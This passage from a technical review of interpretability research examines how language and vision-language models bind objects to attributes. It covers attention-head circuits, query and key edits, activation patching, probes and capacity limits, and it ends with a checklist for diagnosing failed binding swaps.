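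Path patching and pruning then left 38 of the model's 672 heads. One carries information about the swap, nine update the position, 17 bring the resolved label to the answer position, and 11 retrieve the item. With all other heads replaced by their average outputs, this circuit scored 89%, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads, which is close to the 33% expected from guessing among three objects. Accuracy somewhat overstates how well the circuit matches the full model, because its average margin in favour of the right object was only 2.76 logits, compared with 8.87 for the full model.

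### Replacing the attention pattern

Oh and Demberg tested which group selects the item. They kept the host's values and replaced only the attention weights at the final colon with those from a donor. The donor introduces Box S first, with an egg, and Box R second, with a tree. After the swap, Box R contains the egg, so the donor's attention should point to the first item in the list, which in the host is the rabbit.

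Replacing the weights of the 17 label-carrying heads raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79, and replacing those of the 11 retrieving heads raised it by 2.17. As a control, Oh and Demberg used a donor with the same arrangement of boxes but different objects, including an egg in place of the sock. With this donor, replacing the weights of the 17 heads raised the logit of "egg" by only 0.26.

The control is easy to pass, because attention weights don't contain words and the host contains no egg. The main result, a rise in the rabbit's logit, could also occur if the patch only prevented the model from applying the swap, because the rabbit was in Box R beforehand. Editing queries and keys avoids some of this ambiguity, because Oh and Demberg could measure whether attention moved to the predicted item.

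### Changing the label in queries and keys

For each of the 17 heads, Oh and Demberg estimated mean-difference vectors for the queries and keys from 100 prompts with random words. The query edit changes the requested label from i to j. The key edit, applied at the box letters and objects, swaps the labels of items i and j, so the unchanged query should now match item j. Making both edits should restore the original match with item i.

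The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B on 300 prompts. "Attention shift" is the change in the log of the ratio of attention on item j's tokens to attention on item i's, so a shift of 2.66 multiplies the ratio by about 14. "Answer shift" is the change in the difference between the two items' logits (j's minus i's). The last column shows how often the item with the most attention changed from i to j.

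| Edit | Attention shift | Answer shift | Most-attended item switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 | 6% |
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 | 47% |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 | 31% |
| Keys of boxes only | 1.92 | 0.04 | 42% |
| Keys of objects only | 2.25 | 4.35 | 35% |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | 1.57 | 12% |

The combined edit is the most informative, as it was for Feng and Steinhardt's labels in the residual stream. Each edit alone redirects attention, but together they leave it almost unchanged. The edits cancel less completely in the answer, which still shifts by 1.57 logits, about three times as much as with a random direction.

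Editing the box keys moves attention but hardly affects the answer. In "Box S contains the sock", the letter comes before the item, so when a head attends to "S", there is no item information to copy. This edit would have looked as successful as the others if attention had been the only measure.

The 47% refers to attention switches, not changed answers. The full model's average margin was 8.87 logits, so a shift of 4.25 would usually weaken the original answer without changing it. These 17 heads are enough to show matching between queries and keys, but editing them does not reliably swap the attributes.

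### Why Llama responds differently

Oh and Demberg repeated the procedure on three other models. Each cell below shows the attention shift, followed by the share of prompts in which the most-attended item switched. The edits to keys cover both boxes and objects.

| Model | Random direction | Query | Keys | Query and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.28 (6%) | 2.66 (47%) | 2.08 (31%) | −0.12 (12%) |
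| Gemma 3 12B | −0.12 (8%) | 0.26 (4%) | 0.29 (14%) | −0.04 (8%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.10 (5%) | −0.46 (1%) | 1.32 (30%) | 1.69 (34%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 (12%) | 0.18 (6%) | 1.20 (36%) | 0.98 (27%) |

They conclude that the Gemma models match labels between queries and keys, while the Llama models carry the binding information mainly in their keys. The evidence for Gemma 3 12B is weak because editing its queries switched the most-attended item less often than a random direction did, so the combined edit had little effect to cancel.

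In the Llama models, the key edits clearly work and the query edits do not. Editing both together does not cancel the key edit's effect, but this adds little further evidence, because an ineffective query edit should leave that effect in place.

The match cannot depend on the keys alone, since every attention score is computed from both a query and a key. The average difference between queries may miss the part that matters for matching. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their method could underestimate labels that do not combine by addition.

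A fixed preference for one item could also produce the Llama pattern. Suppose a head gives item i's keys a score 1 higher than item j's, whichever box the question names. Changing the query leaves this gap at 1. Exchanging the keys turns it into −1, and doing both also gives −1. If the head matched queries to keys, either edit alone would give −1 and both would give 1. Testing every pair of items equally often in both directions would separate these explanations, because a fixed preference would help one direction and hurt the other.

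Low accuracy does not seem to be the cause. Llama 3.2 3B answered only 71% of the questions correctly, but the results were nearly the same when Oh and Demberg kept only the prompts it answered correctly.

### Editing the request and the layout of an image

A query edit and a key edit can also predict different answers, which makes their roles easier to tell apart. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* achieves this with images of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside. For example:

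| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | star, A | heart, B | circle, C | square, D | Letter inside the star? |
| Donor | circle, E | square, F | star, G | heart, H | Letter inside the heart? |

Qwen3-VL-8B first uses *binding heads* at the shape's name in the question to find the right panel. Patching these heads, or the closely overlapping sets that work best for queries and keys, gave the following results on 500 pairs of prompts, each patched in both directions:

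| What the heads take from the donor | Predicted answer in the example | Cases that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | B, the letter in the host's heart | 81.0% |
| Image keys | C, because the donor's star is in panel 3 | 83.1% |
| Queries and image keys | D, because the donor's heart is in panel 4 | 95.0% |
| Image values | A, no change | 95.4% |

Editing random heads from the same layers changed the answer in at most 0.1% of cases. Here the donor's query and keys together identify the donor's panel, so the combined edit makes the model read the letter in that panel of the host's image rather than restoring the original answer.

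The query patch gave the least clean result, producing D instead of B in 8% of cases. Some queries therefore already contained the donor panel's location as well as the requested shape.

The value patch has no effect because the values these heads copy indicate where a panel is, and the panels are in the same places in both images. Later *gaze heads*, at the answer position, copy the letter itself. Replacing their image values with the donor's made the model answer with the letter that the donor image has at the host's panel location (E in the example) in 93.7% of cases. Whether a value edit can swap an attribute therefore depends on whether the head copies the attribute or only a pointer to it.

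### How hybrid models build the query

Many recent models use softmax attention in only some of their layers. Softmax attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. The other layers use *linear attention*, which compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studies the role of each kind of layer in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0. Its prompts contain a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel", followed by a question about one dictionary key.

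In Qwen3.5-9B, retrieval first appears at layer 19, a softmax layer. A block of three linear-attention layers, called the *Address block*, precedes it. Replacing this block's output at the final token with its output from a donor that had the same dictionary but a different question made the model give the donor's answer in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the prompt format. No other block had this effect.

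The block acts mainly on the query rather than the keys. Zeng and colleagues tested this by recomputing layer 19's attention with either the query or the keys computed without the block. Changing the query lowered the layer's preference for the right entry, measured as a difference in log attention, from 5.45 to 1.36, while changing the keys lowered it only to 4.80.

The request reaches the query through the block's compressed state. Copying that state from the donor just before the final token redirected 99% of answers, while copying only the block's input at the final token redirected none.

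The donor and host share a dictionary, so we cannot tell from the donor's answer whether the request specifies a name or an order index. The block probably does not contain the answer word itself, because versions of the model cut off before layer 19 retrieved at chance, and the transplant moved that layer's attention to the donor's entry. These results are evidence about how the model forms its query, but they are not evidence that it searches by position.

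The request seems to have a similar form in independently trained models. Granite 4.0 1B answered 92% of questions correctly when Qwen3.5-0.8B's Address block replaced its own, using a linear map between the two models' activations. Without any replacement for the block, Granite answered 1% correctly.

### Why an effective edit may target an unnecessary part

Removing the Address block from Qwen3.5-9B reduced layer 19's attention on the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06. In the main prompt format, the model still answered every question correctly, but its preference for the correct value fell by half. The table gives averages over the prompt formats, and for the two largest models it covers several Address blocks together.

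| Model | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 41% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34% | 75% |

Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap in the 9B model to a second, weaker signal from later linear-attention blocks. Suppose the Address block adds 5 to the requested entry's score and the later blocks add 1. Removing the Address block leaves the right entry ahead by 1, so later softmax layers can still retrieve it. Transplanting a different request makes the Address block add 5 to the wrong entry while the later blocks still add 1 to the right one, so the softmax layers retrieve the wrong entry. Changing the block's request is therefore enough to redirect the answer, even though the model can answer correctly without the block.

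Removing the model's earliest linear-attention block reduced accuracy to 1%, but transplanting its output at the final token never redirected the answer. The block preserves the identity of each word, which every lookup depends on, but does not select which entry to retrieve.

Redundancy can also make a correct edit fail. Granite 4.0 7B retrieves the answer at two softmax layers, each with its own Address block. Transplanting the first block moved the first layer's attention to the donor's entry but changed only 3–6% of the answers, because the second layer still had the host's query. Transplanting both blocks changed 90–100% of the answers.

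In the vision-language model, the alternative route begins before the answer position. Blocking the gaze heads from the image still left 88% of answers correct. The researchers looked for other heads at the answer position that might take over, but none could redirect the answer. Tokens between the shape's name and the answer position had already picked up the letter. Blocking those tokens from the image as well reduced accuracy to 2.6%.

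The filter heads come closer to being the model's only way of doing the task. When Sen Sharma and colleagues disabled the 79 heads, accuracy fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they disabled random heads.

### Why value edits can arrive diluted

Because a head weights each value by its attention, changing the value at token j by Δv_j changes the head's output, before its final projection, by

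Δo = Σ_j a_j Δv_j

An edit at a token that receives 25% of a head's attention therefore reaches the head's output at a quarter of its strength. Making the edit four times larger compensates for this, but also increases its effect at any other position where the head attends to that token.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, encountered this problem when adding new associations to a small language model, so that one chosen word would make another more likely. Unlike the binding edits, these changed the model's weights. An edit counted as successful if it moved the second word into the top ten predictions in the right places, did not make that word more likely elsewhere, and raised the model's overall loss by less than 10%. Edits to the value side of attention succeeded in 10% of trials, while edits to feed-forward units, which process each token separately, succeeded in 32%. The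 attention edits had to be about eight times as strong.

Editing the query and key as well worked better because it let the head concentrate its attention on the intended word. Oskin combined such a head with a feed-forward unit two layers later that responded to the head's output. The target word's median rank was 29 where the chosen word had appeared earlier in the text, and 4,970 elsewhere. The strength of the match had to be suited to the head's existing scores, which differ by orders of magnitude between heads.

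*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports a related result for facts stored in a model's weights. When the researchers stopped an editing method from optimising attention weights, so that it could work only through the values, it still changed easy facts, but its success rate on difficult ones dropped significantly. Neither study tested bindings in a prompt, so they support the dilution mechanism but don't show how much dilution weakens a binding swap.

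The gaze-head result shows that dilution need not matter when a patch replaces the values at every image token, because none of the host's image values remain in the mixture. Exchanging two items' values in a list can also reverse which item contributes more to a head's output, even when the head's attention is spread out. If the head gives 60% of its attention to "blue" and 40% to "green", the exchange turns a 20-point lead for "blue" into a 20-point lead for "green". But the exchange has to include every token from which the head can copy either colour.

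## Checking whether a swap holds across layers, tasks and models

Experimenters usually tune an edit on one or two models, choosing the layer, template and step size that work best. The swap may then fail on another model or with a different layer, template or step size, and finding out why can reveal how the model stores and uses the binding.

### Layers

Dai and colleagues changed which box a question asks about by editing the box's letter, so they had to choose a layer for the edit. They tried their order edit at every layer of Llama2-7B and recorded how often the model switched to a new attribute. The edit had a clear effect only at layers 7 to 15, and the largest effect was at layer 8. Plots of the activations also show the order best in roughly these layers.

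Edits before layer 7 may fail because the letter's vector does not contain the order yet. The letter "Z" does not itself indicate that Box Z came first, so attention has to bring that information from the list. The method could also cause the failure, because Dai and colleagues looked for the order direction separately at each layer, and the strongest direction in an early layer may encode something else.

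After layer 15, the information about order has probably reached another token. Path patching in Llama-7B showed that some heads find the item's place at the box's letter and others copy it to the answer position. If a head at layer 12 does this copying, an edit to the letter at layer 8 changes what the head copies, but an edit at layer 16 comes too late because the answer position already has the original order. The letter's vector may still contain the order at layer 16, so a probe could succeed there even though editing the letter has no effect. An experimenter can test this explanation by editing the answer position at the same layer.

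The best settings also differ between models:

| Model | Layer | Step size v | Scale α | Movement per step (αv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 8 | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 10 | 0.65 | 2 | 1.3 |
| FLoat-7B | 10 | 2.55 | 5 | 12.75 |

A step that suits one model could therefore be far too large for another. The fifth attribute's logit rose by up to about 10 in FLoat-7B but only about 5 in Llama2-7B. Much of that difference could be due to step size, since each step was 1.7 times as large in FLoat-7B, though Dai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to order.

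### Tasks

A difference vector might capture something specific to its template, such as the full stop between two countries. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on capital-city prompts with three pairs. As in their grid experiment, they first gave every pair the same label by subtracting the task's own difference vectors. Then they added difference vectors from another task and measured how much accuracy recovered.

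| Source of the added vectors | Accuracy | Share of lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities (the same task) | 88% | 100% |
| Names and countries matched by "respectively" | 87% | 98% |
| People and foods | 80% | 86% |
| Colours and shapes | 71% | 71% |
| People and biographies | 47% | 29% |
| Random vectors | 31% | 2% |
| None | 30% | 0% |

Chance accuracy is 33%. Subtracting a task's vectors and adding them back leaves the activations unchanged, so the 88% is roughly the unedited model's accuracy and serves as a ceiling.

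The vectors from the "respectively" template work almost perfectly, so they can't depend on each pair having its own sentence. The biographies do much worse, probably because a vector from one token again captures only part of each. If the names regain distinct labels but the countries don't, the model still has no way to match them.

This test is more lenient than a swap. The labels only have to be far enough apart in the right subspace, so a borrowed vector can differ from the label the model would have used. A stricter test would take the names' vectors from the food task and the countries' vectors from the capital-city task, because the model could then match them only if the two tasks used compatible labels.

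Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found similar reuse when one object has different attributes in different contexts, such as a cup that is blue in reality but green in a painting. For each of four types of context (counterfactual, belief, fiction and time), they trained a subspace to control which context's colour the model gives. Each subspace also controlled the other types, with a transfer index of 0.71 to 0.89 across three model families, well above the result for random subspaces. The subspaces select between contexts rather than objects, so this is only indirect evidence about binding swaps. They were trained with distributed alignment search, which can find directions that a model does not ordinarily use, though the transfer to untrained contexts makes this less likely.

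### Model size

Feng and Steinhardt repeated their three-pair rotation in Pythia and LLaMA models of different sizes, up to LLaMA-30b. The answers followed the rotation more reliably in larger models, and only the larger models showed clear evidence of binding IDs. They take this as a sign that representations can become more structured as models grow, and speculate that unrelated model families may converge on the same representations.

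A failed edit in a small model is hard to interpret because the model may also struggle with three pairs without an edit. Differences other than size also matter, since Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are close in size but responded differently to query edits.

### Multiple choice

The binding-ID account failed on one of Feng and Steinhardt's tasks. The prompt lists two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review, and the model has to answer with the letter that fits the review. LLaMA-30b could not do this, so they used Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions.

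The donor differed from the host only in that its letters were swapped, giving "A: Negative" and "C: Positive". Feng and Steinhardt copied the end of each line from the donor into the host, varying how many tokens they included. Copying the last part of the option word and the whitespace after it was enough to change nearly all the answers.

These tokens are the same in both prompts, and the options come in the same order. The patch should have changed nothing if the tokens' vectors held only the option and an order label, so the vectors must also contain information about the letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*, because the model attaches the letter to the option instead of giving the two a shared label.

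Direct binding resembles the reflexive signal in longer lists, because the answer comes first. The option's vector may hold the letter itself or only a pointer to it, and the experiment cannot distinguish these because both letters appear in the host. But word order alone does not explain the exception, because vectors from the colours-and-shapes task worked fairly well as binding labels even though the answer there also comes before the word that the question uses.

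*When Models Decide and When They Bind* examines the more common format, in which the question comes before the options, using four-option questions with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It proposes that the model chooses the winning option soon after reading all four, and finds that option's letter only when it is about to answer.

They trained probes on science questions to identify the correct option from activations after the list. They then shuffled the letters without moving the options and reused the probes. At the line break after the last option, a probe in the middle layers could still identify the correct option's place but not its new letter. Close to the answer, the probes identified the letter but not the place.

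Patching the directions that these probes used had a strong effect at the opening bracket just before the letter, but almost none at the line break or at the word "Answer". The researchers infer that the earlier signal does not directly control the answer. But the patches left the vectors at the individual options intact, so the model could have used them to identify the winning option again.

Another of their patches suggests that the model attaches letters to options well before it answers. The host and donor had the same options, but the correct option and one other had swapped letters. The researchers replaced the host's vectors at the line breaks after these two options with the donor's vectors from the line breaks after the same options. The patch scored 1.02 in Llama and 0.76 in Qwen, where 0 is no effect and 1 restores the donor letter's logit. As in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment,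 the tokens after an option seem to carry information about its letter. The late step may be the transfer of the chosen option's letter to the answer position rather than the binding itself.

### Bindings that change

Tang and colleagues studied whether a model updates its bindings as it reads, which a static list can't show. They used seven boxes and instructions that put objects in, take them out or move them. The model might revise a record of every box after each instruction, or it might gather what it needs about one box only after reading the question.

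To find out, they trained two sets of probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last token. One set predicted which box each object was in, and the other predicted whether the object was in the box named in the question. For objects that the text had mentioned, the which-box probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The yes-or-no probes were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that the last token's activations mainly encode the contents of the box in question rather than the contents of every box.

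The updated contents of the affected boxes could still be recorded elsewhere, so Tang and colleagues also probed the instructions themselves, but they could not recover the contents there. At the last token, earlier layers did not hold older states, as they would if the model applied the changes in order across layers. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant statements in parallel once the question has specified a box. This fits Oh and Demberg's evidence that Gemma keeps the original list and applies a swap instruction when it answers.

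The model handles an added object much like one in the original list. It passes on the new object's order through the same subspace, and directions fitted to objects in the list worked equally well for added ones. But when an object is removed, the model marks it in a way that makes the model less likely to name it, whichever box the question is about.

Edits support this explanation. Erasing the mark at the removed object's token made the model name the object again. A probe could detect the removal even more accurately at the box's number, but erasing the information there had no effect. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted three kinds of mistake that the original task could not reveal, and tested each on 300 prompts. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the mark at the best single layer corrected the mistake.

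| Situation | Left out, CodeLlama-13B | Left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Corrected, CodeLlama-13B | Corrected, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The last correction rate for Llama-3.1-70B is based on very few mistakes. The rate for CodeLlama-13B is probably lower because the model must also determine which instruction came last, and erasing the mark doesn't help with that.

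These results suggest that a swap has limited effects. Exchanging the order labels of two boxes should redirect a question about either one. But if the text later removes an object, the model may suppress it in both boxes, because it marks the object as removed regardless of which box the object belongs to.

### Sorting prompts by whether the edit works

An average success rate of 50% could mean that an edit works half the time on every prompt, or always on half of them. Li and colleagues developed a method to tell these cases apart:

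1. Keep only the prompts that the unedited model answers correctly.
2. Choose an edit and an account of what it should do. Here the edit replaces the whole vector at the answer position, and the account says that this vector carries the order index.
3. Patch every pair of prompts in both directions. Link two prompts if both patches give the predicted answers, then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links exist.
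4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new prompt belongs to this group.

They applied it to lists of ten people filling containers with drinks, using the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. Only 24% of the possible links existed. The group in which the order account worked consisted mostly of questions about the first three items and the last, so the grouping reveals the mid-list failure without a plot of success by position.

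When a classifier that used only the item's place in the list selected new prompts, 90% of patches gave the predicted answer. Only 81% of pairs were linked, because a link requires success in both directions (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). With a classifier that used internal features, 98% of patches succeeded and 97% of pairs were linked. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into many features of which only a few are active at once. The model's activations therefore help predict when the order edit will work, beyond what the item's place in the list can predict.

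However, the method can overstate an edit's success. If two prompts ask about the same place in the list, the order account predicts that patching will leave the answer unchanged, so an edit that does nothing counts as a success. When a group covers only four places in equal numbers, about a quarter of its pairs ask about the same place, compared with a tenth in the full set.

This problem was serious in Li and colleagues' experiment on facts about cities, which looked for a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that carried a city's language. The method found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities. Swaps within each group succeeded about 98% of the time, but those swaps should change nothing because the cities share a language. Swaps between cities with different languages mostly failed. Scoring only the pairs for which the account predicts a new answer would avoid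 this problem.

### How many pairs a model can hold

A swap can't succeed reliably if the unedited model has already lost track of the pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured this limit with their key-value lists. They define K₅₀ as the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from the model's accuracy on a single pair to chance. Across models with up to 3 billion parameters, it grew with the number of parameters N as

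K₅₀ = cN^0.82

Doubling a model's size therefore raises its limit by a factor of about 1.8. The fit uses eleven models from only four families and explains 73% of the variation on a logarithmic scale, so the exponent is uncertain (its interval runs from 0.67 to 1.25).

A coarser measurement on 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters gives less regular results. It records the smallest tested number of pairs at which recall drops below the halfway point, and the largest number tested is 24.

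| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Limit at each size (pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.41, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 3, 10, 24, 16 |

The number of pairs a model can track hardly changes across the Pythia family, although Feng and Steinhardt found that their edits worked better in its larger models. These findings are compatible, because a model may match labels more cleanly without being able to track more of them. A three-pair test is close to the limit for every Pythia model, at least on this task, so experimenters should also report the model's accuracy without edits on lists of the same length.

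With eight pairs, adding 256 tokens of unrelated filler before the question also reduced median recall from 54% to 20% across eight models. Even with a single pair, the filler reduced recall by a median of 14 percentage points across twelve models. A swap in a padded prompt may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to order.

Good average recall doesn't guarantee that a swap leaves the rest of the list intact. If a model correctly answers 95% of questions about each of ten pairs, it gets all ten right between 50% and 95% of the time, depending on how its errors coincide, and 60% of the time if the errors are independent. A test of one swap in a long list should therefore also check the pairs that weren't swapped.

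Recall also can't show why a model fails. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a simple formula for the recall rate:

p = b + (1 − b)sa

Here s is the chance that the model still has the pair, a is the chance that it can then retrieve it, and b is the chance of guessing correctly. If b is 4%, a recall rate of 52% could mean that the model has lost half the pairs, or that it has kept them all but can retrieve only half.

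A probe isn't sufficient evidence either, because the model may not use what the probe recovers, as with the removal signal at the box's number. A probe can also fail at a token that the model relies on. In a list of the form "object: value", a probe at the object cannot recover the value, because the value comes later, and in four models such a probe scored about as well as chance. But the object may still hold the label that the model uses to find the value. Ravulapalli and Chadha recommend exchanging the suspected label and predicting which answer should change, instead of checking only whether accuracy falls.

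### Labels for places in an image

In models that read images, the label can be a place in the picture. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* calls these labels *position IDs* and reports evidence for them in seven models. In its task, the model sees several coloured shapes with a description of all but one, and has to complete the description. In Qwen2-VL, one set of heads finds the places of the described objects (layers 12 to 16), another selects the place of the undescribed object (layers 18 and 19), and a third retrieves that object's colour and shape (layers 20 to 27).

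To find these heads, the researchers used images of two objects and a donor in which the objects had swapped places. Patching the heads that find a described object's place should make the model confuse the two objects and describe the same one again. Patching the heads that select the missing object's place should have the same effect, but at the last token and in later layers. The results followed this pattern, which shows that the location passes from one token to another through the layers. With only two objects, though, a patch that merely disrupted the choice could also make the model describe the same object again.

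The paper links binding errors, in which a model gives an object the wrong features, to this process. These errors often begin with interference as the model retrieves the position IDs. Swapping colours or shapes would not correct such an error, because the model would still retrieve features from the wrong position.

Position IDs could also explain the image swaps by Saravanan and colleagues. Their two objects always occupied the same two places, so the vector for "second object minus first" was also the vector for one place minus the other. They found that changing the objects' rotary positions did not affect the answers. This does not rule out that explanation, because the edit changes only the apparent token positions, and the vectors may already contain the objects' places in the image. Varying the places independently of the order in which the text mentions the objects would separate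 the two explanations.

An edit can also miss part of an object more easily in an image than in text. Each shape covered 25 patches in each of two crops, and the edits worked best when they included three extra patches on every side in both crops. These edits covered up to 242 tokens per object, compared with two for a name in Feng and Steinhardt's text prompts.

### A checklist for failed and misleading swaps

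| What may have gone wrong | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| The information has moved to another token | The edit works in an earlier layer, and in the failing layer an edit at the later token works |
| The edit missed some copies of the information | Editing each location alone has little effect, but editing them together changes the answer |
| The vector is specific to its template | The task's own vectors restore accuracy, while borrowed ones leave it near chance |
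| The model cannot do the task with this many pairs or this much filler | Accuracy is already low on the same prompts without an edit |
| The order signal is too blurred | Edits work at the ends of the list, while those aimed at the middle often produce a neighbouring item |
| The model has bound the answer directly to the option | Patching an option with the same wording and order brings over the donor's letter |
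| A later instruction does not depend on the binding | An object that the text removes from one box disappears from the others too |
| The account predicts no change for many of the tested pairs | Success is high overall but falls when only pairs with a new predicted answer count |
| The model does not use the information that the probe recovers | The probe is accurate, but changing its directions leaves the answer the same |
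| The edit works through a direction that the model does not normally use | Patching one direction changes the answer, but patching the whole component that contains it does not |
| The model family responds differently to query and key edits | Key edits redirect attention, but query edits of the same kind do not |
| Order and place in the image always vary together | The effect follows an object's place once the two vary independently |
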